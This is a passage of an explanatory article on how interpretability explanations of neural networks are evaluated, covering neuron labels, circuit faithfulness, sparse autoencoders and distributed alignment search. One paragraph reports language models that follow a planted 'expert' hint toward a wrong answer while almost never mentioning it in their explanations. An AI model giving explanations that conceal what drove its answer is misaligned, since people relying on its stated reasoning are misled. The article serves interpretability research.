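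The correlation only lightly penalises descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "active on the word *stop*" omits this condition. Suppose a text of 100 tokens contains "stop" five times, four of them after "don't" or "won't". If the feature is either on or off, the description scores 0.89. In a text of 10,000 tokens where "stop" appears 100 times, only ten of them after "don't" or "won't", the same description scores 0.31. A test that uses mostly passages where the feature is active will therefore give a vague description too high a score.

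The score also doesn't measure what a neuron does to the rest of the network. OpenAI's summary of the method mentions a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences, and "activates on full stops" would score equally well in both cases. OpenAI also warned that high-scoring descriptions could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

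Later in 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied two harder tests to GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. The first checked whether a neuron activates on all the texts that refer to the described concept and only those. The second checked whether intervening on the neuron changes how the model handles the concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates on the first test, and the second found little or no causal effect. Newer models may write better descriptions, but a score that ignores causal effects still can't show whether a neuron affects how the model handles the concept.

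### Random explanations as baselines

Always guessing the most common answer is too weak a baseline for an intervention, because almost any change to a network has some effect. A random explanation of the same size and kind is a better baseline.

Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The proposed circuit consisted of six attention heads, units that move information between word positions. Its combined faithfulness score was 36.0%, compared with 35.6% for six heads picked at random.

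However, the combined score hides a real difference between the circuit and the random heads. It averages sufficiency (how much of the result the chosen heads account for) and comprehensiveness (how much the result suffers when they are disabled). The circuit scored 100% on sufficiency, compared with 46.7% for the random heads, but only 22.0% on comprehensiveness, compared with 28.8% for the random heads. Mahale attributes the low comprehensiveness to backup heads that take over. The exact figures deserve little weight because the study was part of a master's thesis and used 50 prompts, but without the random heads, readers would have had no baseline for interpreting the combined score of 36%.

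Korznikov and colleagues applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders trained on real activations. They fixed either the features' directions or their activation patterns at random values and trained the rest. These partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the researchers used the features to edit the model's behaviour, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder's features match the model's own.

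A random baseline can also be too easy to beat. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. With this hint, three models chose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often, yet they almost never mentioned the expert when asked to explain their answers. To test whether the computation that produced the explanation used the hint anyway, Eftekharizadeh found a pattern of activation in one model that predicted very accurately which answer the expert had named. Changing this pattern had a larger effect than changing a random pattern with similar geometry.

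Eftekharizadeh also scrambled the labels saying which answer the expert had named and fitted a new pattern in the same way. The new pattern produced 61–76% of the original effect, so most of that effect had nothing to do with the hint's content. Only the remainder could count as evidence for the explanation, and the study concludes that this wasn't enough to establish it.

### Why circuit scores are unstable

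In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders reported in *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* that a circuit could be faithful on average while its scores varied widely across individual inputs. In June 2026, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each input, and the scores still varied greatly, which suggests that the variation is not only due to an average circuit suiting some inputs better than others.

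Unfaithfulness is the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and the perfect score of 1. On one prompt in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, which rose to around 80 as more connections were added.

A larger circuit can score worse than a smaller one on a single input because the smaller one may match the full network's result by coincidence. Suppose four connections contribute 10, −9, 8 and −8, so the full network's result is 1. A circuit of the first two also gives 1, so it has a perfect faithfulness score of 1. Adding the third connection brings the circuit closer to the full network, but raises both its result and its faithfulness score to 9. Testing many inputs makes such coincidences less likely.

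The size of the jump comes from dividing by a small number. Imagine two inputs:

| | Change in the full network | Change in the circuit | Gap | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Input B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.375 |

The circuit's output differs more from the network's on input B, but its score is far worse on input A, where the network barely responds. Wu and colleagues similarly found that the inputs with the worst scores tended to be those where the full network responded weakly, and that the gap between circuit and network tended to be smaller on those inputs.

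A circuit captures a smaller share of a weak response because the many minor connections outside it make up a larger part of the total. These connections contribute about the same amount whether the response is weak or strong, while the most important connections contribute much more when it is strong.

Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the variation between inputs is harmless. The trends appeared across three tasks in two small models, although many individual correlations were not statistically significant. The researchers recommend adding up the changes over all inputs before dividing, so that weak responses count for less. For inputs A and B, this gives an unfaithfulness of 0.12, whereas the separate scores average about 10.

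But errors in opposite directions cancel in this total. The circuit overshoots by 0.20 on input A and undershoots by 0.30 on input B, so the net error is only 0.10. Reporting the gap on each input as well would reveal the larger errors.

Repeating a search with new prompts from the same source may also produce a noticeably different circuit, and rewording the prompts can change the circuit even more. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and measured how many connections the resulting circuits shared. Their improved search method generally made the circuits more alike, but it did not consistently make them more faithful. A good faithfulness score therefore doesn't rule out other circuits that would score as well.

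### Human approval and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that asking people whether an explanation seems right measures its plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the network. Researchers have since compared the two directly.

In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model explains its answer in a different language from the input. They translated three English datasets into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, checking facts and detecting hate speech. Two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, each gave an answer, copied the words from the input that supported it without translating them, and wrote an explanation in either the input's language or English.

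To measure plausibility, the researchers calculated how much the copied words overlapped with the words people had marked as evidence. In a separate check, this overlap had a correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings of how convincing the explanations were, so it is a reasonable but imperfect measure. To measure faithfulness, they masked the copied words and counted how often the answer changed. This is the same comprehensiveness test, applied to words in the input instead of parts of the network.

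When Qwen explained its answers to the Hindi sentence-pair questions in English instead of Hindi, overlap with the human-marked words rose from 0.417 to 0.467. But masking the copied words changed the answer in only 46.1% of cases, down from 71.9%. In Bengali, overlap rose from 0.375 to 0.507, while the share of answers that changed after masking fell from 48.8% to 41.9%. The models' accuracy on the tasks hardly changed, so these drops were not simply due to poorer understanding of the questions.

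Comprehensiveness fell in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, and the drop was statistically significant in 19. The overlap rose in only 16, so plausibility and faithfulness often moved in opposite directions. Four of the eight exceptions involved hate speech, where English explanations often lost slurs and other culturally specific cues.

The evidence on faithfulness is also mixed. In all 24 combinations, the copied words alone reproduced the answer more often when the explanation was in English, which researchers would usually count as an improvement. Banerjee and colleagues take the two results together as a sign that the models were choosing words that made a neat justification, when other words in the input would have led to the same answer. That is plausible, but masking can underrate an explanation when the input contains redundant clues. If either of two phrases is enough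 to produce the answer, masking one does not change the answer, even if the model used both.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, looked for a relationship between human agreement and faithfulness across hundreds of individual explanations. They used two automatic methods for finding the words that mattered to a model. One relies on the model's attention layers, and the other on how sensitive the output is to each word. They kept the top 20% of words, removed or replaced the rest, and measured how much of the model's original confidence survived:

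score retained = (score with the chosen words − score with empty input) ÷ (score with full input − score with empty input)

In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty input 0.50, a difference of 0.28. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, which is 0.22 above the empty input, so the two words retain 0.22 ÷ 0.28, or 79%, of the difference. Basu and Chakraborty then repeated the test with 50 random sets of the same number of words. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

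On the sentence-pair task, they compared these win rates with how well the chosen words matched the ones people had marked. Across three models and both methods, with 351 to 493 examples each, every correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value. An explanation's match with human judgement was therefore essentially useless for predicting whether it was faithful.

Basu and Chakraborty also found explanations that did worse than random words. They tested seven models on four English tasks with both methods, in 56 combinations. In 18 of these, the explanations did worse more often than not when they deleted the other words. In some film reviews, the sensitivity method selected the word "a" but not the adjectives.

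However, their measure of faithfulness is unstable. For one model on the sentence-pair task, the attention method's win rate was 86.4% when they deleted the other words and 42.6% when they replaced them with words from other examples. This instability can hide a real relationship, and the samples were too small to rule out a weak one. Basu and Chakraborty estimate that they had about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 or more. But even a correlation of 0.14 would mean that human agreement accounted for only about 2% of the variation in faithfulness scores.

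## Choosing the units: single neurons or distributed features

An explanation can fit a researcher's data perfectly and still describe the wrong parts of the network. Suppose a network stores two features, A and B, in two neurons. Neuron 1 holds A + B and neuron 2 holds A − B. In data that contain only A, neuron 1 always equals A, so it looks like an A detector. In data that contain only B, the same neuron always equals B, so it looks like a B detector. Each label explains 100% of the neuron's variance in its own dataset, and each fails when A and B appear together:

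| A | B | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Neuron 1's activation is A + B and neuron 2's is A − B, so half their sum is always A and half their difference is always B. "Half the sum is A" is almost as easy to grasp as "neuron 1 detects A", and it is always correct. The explanation "neuron 1 detects A" fails only because it uses a single neuron as its unit.

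A full description of neuron 1 as A + B would also be accurate. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes neurons this way, as weighted sums of concepts. This works well for two concepts, but a neuron that helps represent hundreds of features needs a very long sum, and the same features reappear in the descriptions of many other neurons.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

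Researchers at Google ran into this problem with BERT, a language model the company released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined whether single neurons in the model's final layer had meanings that people could recognise. They used the common method of finding the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and looking for what those inputs share.

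They gave BERT 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages collected for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the activations of the layer's 768 neurons. Then they picked neurons at random and, for each one, read the ten sentences from each dataset that activated it most.

On the Quora data, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. On the question-answering passages, the sentences that activated it most began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have found a clear and convincing label for the neuron that did not fit the other two.

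To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were a neuron's top ten or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons but for only 14% of the random selections, so they were not imagining most of the patterns. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and the average neuron had 2.5 different ones across the four datasets.

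Bolukbasi and colleagues ran the same test on random directions, which are weighted sums of all the neurons' activations with the weights chosen at random. Annotators found patterns just as often, in 82% of cases, so combining neurons doesn't solve the problem by itself. In the two-neuron example, half the sum works because it undoes the network's mixing of A and B. An arbitrary combination, such as 0.9 times neuron 1 plus 0.3 times neuron 2, gives 1.2A + 0.6B, which is still a mixture.

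One of three proposed causes is that each dataset covers only a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could use BERT's activations to identify which dataset most sentences came from, so the top sentences from Quora and those from the novels lie in different regions of activation space.

Another cause is that BERT gives similar activations to sentences about similar things. The ten most northerly households in a country may all belong to fishermen because neighbours often do the same work, even if fishing does not become more common further north. Similarly, a neuron's top ten sentences may share a topic because their activations are close together, even if the neuron does not represent that topic. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how closely the distances among a neuron's top sentences matched the distances between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to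 1, the match averaged 0.026 where annotators had seen a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. The difference is statistically significant, but both numbers are small, so this clustering may be only part of the explanation.

The third cause is the annotators themselves. One reported 56 patterns for every 100 directions and another reported 160.

The illusion remained when the researchers left out unusual sentences, which could also have produced it. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric had been in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most isolated 1% of Quora sentences had made up 48% of all top-ten places.

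BERT did have some directions with a stable meaning. The researchers divided each dataset into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. In any single dataset, 23–30% of neuron–word pairs passed this test, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four datasets. That is still far above the chance rate, which would be less than one in ten million if the four tests were independent. But most of the relationships found in one dataset do not hold in all the others.

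These results come from one layer of an old model, although an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same thing. Reading top examples also has a weakness that more datasets would not fix. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* reports that a neuron's effect on a network's output comes fairly evenly from all inputs. A label based on the ten inputs that activate the neuron most therefore ignores most of what it does.

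### The appeal of single neurons

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, suggest that researchers keep returning to single neurons because people find it very hard to think about spaces with hundreds of dimensions, and so turn to something with one dimension, such as a neuron's activation.

The bell curve shows how intuition can fail in many dimensions. With one measurement, most values lie close to the average. With 1,000 independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, nearly every point lies in a thin shell about 32 units (the square root of 1,000) from the centre.

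Leavitt and Morcos argue that a picture of the input that most activates a neuron encourages people to believe that the picture is typical of what the neuron responds to, that the neuron handles a separate part of the task, and that other neurons work in the same way. Any of these beliefs can be false. For example, if a neuron responds to images of random static, a program that constructs an input to maximize the neuron's activation may produce a plain grey square.

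Experiments can test whether easily labelled neurons matter more to a network than others. A neuron is class-selective if it responds much more to some categories, such as dogs, than to others. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues disabled neurons one at a time and found that selective neurons mattered no more to a network's accuracy than hard-to-label ones, and possibly less. Other researchers got the same result with single neurons, but selectivity seemed to help slightly when they disabled several together. Evidence from language models also conflicts. In one experiment, disabling neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than disabling others, but in another, disabling a well-known "sentiment neuron" barely affected the network's ability to recognise sentiment.

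Disabling neurons can only show how a network performs without parts it had during training. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained new networks with a penalty that discouraged class selectivity. Reducing selectivity mostly did not hurt performance, and it improved performance in some networks. This is good evidence that a network can classify images without neurons that are easy to label by class. It does not show which patterns across neurons the network uses instead, or whether those patterns would be easy to understand.

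Leavitt and Morcos write that an intuitive method is better than an unintuitive one if the two are otherwise equal. They want researchers to turn their intuitions into hypotheses that an experiment could refute. For instance, researchers could disable a pattern across neurons and compare the damage with that from disabling single neurons.

Single neurons are not arbitrary units, however. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested this by rotating the activations of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. A rotation replaces each neuron with a mixture of neurons without losing information. The original neurons were clearly easier to label than the mixtures, whereas both would have been equally easy if neurons were arbitrary units. Of 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer, 194 counted as interpretable, including 114 that matched objects.

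*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) found a much lower figure for the same layer. It showed people artificial images designed to activate AlexNet's units as strongly as possible. Fewer than 5% of the units in this layer or the next produced images that people consistently recognised as familiar objects. The higher count also included units for colours, textures and scenes, and an artificial image can look strange even if the unit responds to something ordinary. The share of neurons that are "interpretable" therefore depends heavily on the test. Even a neuron that is easier to label than a random mixture of neurons can be harder to understand than a well-chosen mixture.

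### Neurons and principal components in AlexNet

Principal component analysis is a standard way to choose the mixtures. It finds the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

In the two-neuron example, principal component analysis recovers A and B if they vary independently and by different amounts. If A varies more, the first component is proportional to the sum of the neurons, which is 2A, and the second is proportional to their difference, which is 2B. If A and B vary equally, the variance is the same in every direction, and the method cannot separate them. It also never finds more components than there are neurons, so it could not give each of the three colours in two dimensions a separate direction.

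Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, compared principal components with neurons in AlexNet on how completely they account for a layer and how well people can interpret them. In the first fully connected layer, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variance in the activations. Accounting for the same share took 2,782 neurons, about 66 times as many.

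Principal components were bound to do better in this comparison, because the method chooses them to capture as much variance as possible. The size of the gap still matters, because a person might study 42 units in a few days but nobody could keep 2,782 in mind.

Dey and colleagues also removed units one after another, starting with those that varied most, and measured how quickly AlexNet's accuracy fell. In most layers, removing components lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of neurons. This is closer to a test of what the network uses, but it isn't entirely fair, because removing 42 components also removes much more of the activation than removing 42 neurons.

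For the user study, images were arranged from low to high along each component and each neuron. Twenty-two people saw the images in this order and in a shuffled order, and tried to pick the version that changed smoothly from left to right. On average, they did better with components than with neurons in every layer. The difference was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

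In AlexNet, choosing units spread across many neurons improved both accuracy and intelligibility. The study does not establish how well people understood the components, because someone can see that a row of images changes smoothly without being able to say what is changing. Dey and colleagues' finding also concerns a small network that is more than a decade old.

### Human experiments with newer image classifiers

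Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, ran larger experiments to test which units people understand better. The first version had 560 participants. A March 2026 revision reports 481, drops one of the original experiments and adds a second network.

In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit, nine that contrasted with them, and two new images. The participant had to choose the new image that belonged with the strongly activating ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some participants saw images for single neurons and others for distributed features.

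The distributed features came from a method that, like a sparse autoencoder, expresses activations as a sum of patterns from a learned list. Neither the amount of each pattern nor the numbers within it can be negative. The activations come from ReLUs, so they are never negative either, and the restriction therefore rules out patterns that could not occur.

With the image classifier ResNet50, participants chose correctly 83.5% of the time for distributed features and 78.8% for neurons. Colin and colleagues noticed that participants could sometimes choose correctly without understanding the unit. If the contrasting images showed monkeys and one of the new images also showed a monkey, a participant could rule that image out and pick the other.

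A repeat of the experiment used contrasting images from categories as similar as possible to those of the strongly activating images. People then scored 85.1% for distributed features and 76.2% for neurons, which is 70% and 52% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The advantage of distributed features grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points, although in the original analysis the change between the two experiments was not statistically significant. The advantage was also larger in deeper layers, which are closer to the output.

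The other network, VGG16, gave a smaller difference, 81.5% against 77.1%. To see why the networks differed, Colin and colleagues measured how widely each learned pattern spreads across neurons:

concentration = (√number of neurons − sum of entries ÷ length of pattern) ÷ (√number of neurons − 1)

The length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With four neurons, the pattern (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1 because it uses a single neuron, and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0 because it uses all four equally. The pattern (1, 1, 0, 0) has a sum of 2 and a length of 1.41, so it scores 0.59.

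ResNet50's patterns were more spread out than VGG16's. The two networks were about equally easy to understand when judged by single neurons alone, at 76.2% and 77.1%, but ResNet50 was ahead when judged by distributed features. A researcher who ranks networks by how interpretable their neurons are may therefore partly be ranking them by how much they mix features.

These experiments support the claim about intelligibility better than the claim about accuracy. The 2024 version reported that ResNet50 relied significantly more on the distributed features than on the neurons, except in its earliest block of layers. The 2026 revision, which estimates each unit's importance by how sensitive the output is to it, found no significant difference between the two for ResNet50. Colin and colleagues also acknowledged in the first version that grouping images correctly is only a loose substitute for understanding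 why they belong together.

An automatic measure supports the human results. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) clustered similar activations and defined a direction from each cluster. These directions were more interpretable than the individual neurons, according to a score based on how similar a unit's images are to each other. Low-scoring neurons yielded directions as interpretable as those from high-scoring neurons, as expected if the information is present but mixed.

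Participants in newer experiments do more demanding tasks. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), they predicted where in a new image a sparse autoencoder's feature would be active. This is closer to a test of predictive accuracy than choosing between two pictures. Features from networks trained without human labels, and from large general-purpose vision models, were consistently harder to predict than features from networks trained on labelled images. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) adds a test of whether people can describe the feature accurately. This matters for plain-language explanations because a person might point to the right part of an image without having a word for what is there.

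Whether distributed units are easier to understand than single neurons depends on how researchers find them and which network they study. A random direction in BERT was no easier to understand than a neuron. Principal components were easier to understand than neurons in AlexNet, as were learned features in ResNet50 and VGG16, but a learned feature from a large modern vision model may still be hard to understand.

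### What sparse autoencoder features leave out

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known way to look for distributed features in language models. Unlike principal component analysis, they can find many more features than there are neurons, so they could in principle find a separate feature for each of the three colours.

A sparse autoencoder never reproduces a model's activations exactly, and the missing part affects the model's performance. In 2024 OpenAI trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4, the largest with 16 million features. When the researchers passed GPT-4's activations through a sparse autoencoder, its performance dropped to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. An explanation that uses only the features therefore describes this weakened version of GPT-4.

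A sparse autoencoder can also divide the activations in a way that hides how the network organises them. For example, a network that sees 10 shapes in 10 colours could represent a red square by combining a feature for red with a feature for square. It would then need only 20 features to cover all 100 combinations. Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of interpretability research, points out that such combinations are very good for interpretability, because people can understand the parts separately even when they combine in an enormous number of ways.

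But describing a red square this way uses two features. A sparse autoencoder with a long enough list could instead learn one feature for each combination, such as red squares or blue squares, up to 100. It would reproduce the activations equally well with half as many features active, and its training rewards using fewer features. Every entry would have a clear meaning, but the list would not show that colour and shape are separate. If purple triangles were missing from the training data, a person with the 20 features could still predict how the network would represent one, whereas the longer list would have no entry for it.

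### Features that form a curve

A quantity such as a position or a count causes a different problem, because it can take many values in a definite order. The obvious way to store a count is along a straight line, with larger counts further along. A weighted sum of the activations can then only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay the same as the count increases, so it cannot be high at 40 and low at both 0 and 80.

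Placing the counts on a curve solves this. If counts from 0 to 80 are spread evenly around half a circle, with 0 at 0 degrees, 40 at 90 degrees and 80 at 180 degrees, the network can measure how far each point lies in the direction of 90 degrees. This measurement is 1 for a count of 40, 0.71 for 20 and 60, and 0 for 0 and 80, so it works as a detector for "about 40".

A sparse autoencoder's features are straight directions, so it has to cover the curve in pieces. Five features spaced 45 degrees apart would detect counts of about 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80. A count of 30 falls midway between two of them, so if the autoencoder uses only one feature at a time, its best reproduction misses about 15% of the point's squared distance from the centre. With nine features, the worst error is about 4%. Adding more features reduces the error further but never eliminates it. Using two neighbouring features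 together would reproduce every point exactly in this example, but the description would still be a list of separate pieces, which wouldn't show that 40 comes between 20 and 60.

Researchers at Anthropic found a real case of this in 2025, when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line in text with a fixed line width. The model must track how many characters are on the current line, although it reads text in tokens of different lengths. If a line has room for 60 characters and already holds 54, a space and the word "because" will not fit, so the model should start a new line.

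In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues report features that are active over overlapping ranges of character counts. A researcher looking at one of them might reasonably label it "about 40 characters into the line". When the team looked at the activations directly, they found that the count is represented by position along a single curve in a small number of dimensions, and that the features were pieces of that curve.

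Knowing about the curve also makes it easier to explain the next step, in which the model compares the current count with the line width. The researchers found attention heads that do this by turning one curve relative to another. On the half circle, turning by 22.5 degrees adds 10 characters to any count, taking 20 to 30 and 50 to 60. To check whether 10 characters remain, the network can turn the point for the current count by that angle and test whether it lands on the point for the line width. The real curve is more complicated than a half circle, but the principle is the same, and one rotation covers every count. An account using five count features and five width features would have to describe up to 25 pairs, and it would be less exact. Description length can measure this saving in bits.

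The separate features are a valid description and a convenient way to discover that a model keeps a count. Someone who only wants to know when a line is nearly full could monitor one or two of them. But on their own, they amount to a long list of detectors with no general rule for how the model uses them. The curve is harder to picture than a labeled neuron, but it lets us predict more with fewer statements.

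One case cannot show how common curves are. A curve is reasonable to expect for a character count, which has a natural order, but less so for a feature such as the presence of French. Dates, ages, distances and positions in a list are also ordered. A researcher who finds several neighbouring detectors for such a quantity should check whether they are pieces of the same curve before treating each as a separate part of the mechanism.

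## Testing a story by changing distributed features

Swapping activations between two inputs can be an unfair test of an explanation if the network stores the relevant value as a distributed feature. Swapping any group of neurons will then transfer too much or too little information, so even a true explanation will fail the test.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to solve this problem. DAS looks for patterns across neurons and swaps those instead.

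### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has two neurons and decides whether two statements, p and q, are both true. Each statement is 1 if true and 0 if false:

neuron 1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

neuron 2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if the neurons' values add up to more than 1.8. The output is always correct, because the sum is 1.88 when both statements are true and at most 1.28 otherwise.

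Suppose a researcher thinks that neuron 1 stores p and neuron 2 stores q. When only q is true, the neurons hold (−0.34, 0.94). When both are true, they hold (0.60, 1.28). If the researcher is right, copying neuron 1's value from the second run into the first should make p true, and the network should output "true". But the neurons now hold (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

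The network stores p and q separately, but each is spread across both neurons, because the neurons hold the point (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating the neuron values from the two runs back gives (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing p in the first run with p from the second gives (1, 1). Rotating that forward gives (0.60, 1.28), so the network answers "true" as predicted.

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it:

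1. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate values, such as p and q. They also choose a layer of the network and how many dimensions each value may take up.
2. For many pairs of inputs, they work out what the algorithm would output if one intermediate value came from the other input.
3. A computer runs the network on both inputs and rotates both sets of activations. It copies the chosen coordinates from one to the other, rotates the result back and lets the network finish.
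4. The computer compares the network's output with the algorithm's and adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch. It repeats this many times without changing the network's weights.
5. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the output the algorithm predicts.

A rotation can only mix neurons together, which limits how much of the algorithm the search can supply by itself. DAS is still in use. *PLOT* (2026) describes it as expressive and accurate, but notes that researchers may have to repeat the search at many places in a network.

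### The equality task

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "true" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. For example, the answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and "false" for (A, B, C, C). A person would probably check each pair for a match and then compare the two results. The researchers wanted to know whether the network does the same.

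In the first layer, which had 16 neurons, DAS found a rotation for which every swap gave the predicted output. A search through groups of neurons got the predicted output for only 60% of swaps, where guessing would give 50%. The grouping closest to the learned rotation reached only 73%. The intuitive algorithm described this layer exactly, but someone who tested only groups of neurons would have rejected it.

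The perfect score was the best of three runs, and it was measured on the same data that DAS used to learn the rotation. It applied only to the first layer. The same algorithm scored 57% in the second layer and 50% in the third.

A network could pass this test without storing whether a pair matches. It could store the two objects and compare them later, since swapping both objects also swaps whether they match. To check this, Geiger and colleagues tried to use a second rotation to find the first object's identity inside the part that supposedly stored "the first pair matches". The best score was 51%, so the network does seem to store whether the pair matches, not the objects.

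The same check gave a different result for a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed by one word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". The intuitive algorithm decides whether the first word implies the second, and reverses the answer if the sentences contain "not". DAS again found a perfect match. But the part that supposedly stored "taxi implies car" could be split into one part for each word, with scores of up to 98%. BERT was apparently storing the two words themselves, which the perfect match had not shown.

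### A swap that works through an unused neuron

A swap can also give the predicted output by a route that the network never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies its input. For an input x, the network's three neurons hold (x, 0, x), and its output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3. Neuron 1 has no effect on the output, and neuron 2 is always 0, so the network copies x through neuron 3.

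Now suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and on 3, and swaps activations from the second run into the first. If the swapped part carries x, the output should change from 1 to 3:

| Swap | Neurons afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

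The last swap changes the sum of neurons 1 and 2 from 1 to 3 and keeps their difference at 1, so neuron 1 becomes 2 and neuron 2 becomes 1. The output is then 2 × 1 + 1, or 3.

This works for every pair of inputs, so the direction (1, 1, 0) gets a perfect score, just as neuron 3 does, but neither neuron it combines carries x to the output. Makelov and colleagues call neuron 1 disconnected, because changing it never affects the output, and neuron 2 dormant, because it could affect the output but does not vary in normal use. The swap uses the variation in neuron 1 to switch on neuron 2. DAS searches for any direction that gives the right outputs, so it can find this one as easily as the real one.

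### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They used the same sentences about Mary and John as Mahale, in which the right answer is the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record in the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second. The residual stream is a running total to which every layer adds its output. Later heads read this information and copy the other name.

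An MLP layer, which is an ordinary layer of neurons, lies between these heads. The earlier research had found that it played no significant part in the task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for one direction in this layer that stores the position of the repeated name, and for another in the residual stream. They then measured how much each swap reduced the logarithm of the odds that GPT-2 gives the right name over the wrong one. A reduction of 0% means the swap had no effect, and more than 100% means the odds now favor the wrong name on average, which is the aim of the swap.

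| Swap | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP layer has plenty of disconnected directions. Its 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 numbers in the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions cannot affect anything. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, most of the effect disappeared. Swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in both tests. (Every part of the residual stream can affect something later on, so there the researchers removed whatever the three most important later heads cannot read.)

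They also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers and still found a direction that worked, and its effect was even stronger. The existence of such a direction is therefore weak evidence of what the layer has learned. They expect to find one in most MLP layers between two parts of a network that exchange information.

The problem also affects research on where a model stores facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions in MLP layers that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction, and swapping the whole layer did almost nothing. Other researchers had been puzzled that they could edit a fact by changing a layer that did not seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by switching on a dormant direction, so a successful edit is weak evidence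 that the fact is stored in that layer.

One recommended check is to remove the part of a direction that is disconnected from the output, repeat the swap, and compare the result with a swap of the whole component. Another is to test whether the part that affects the output varies in normal use. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is safer in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers pass on at that position has to go through it. Researchers should also find out which parts of the network write to the direction and which read from it, because this can't be determined from outputs alone.

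### The reply from the developers of DAS

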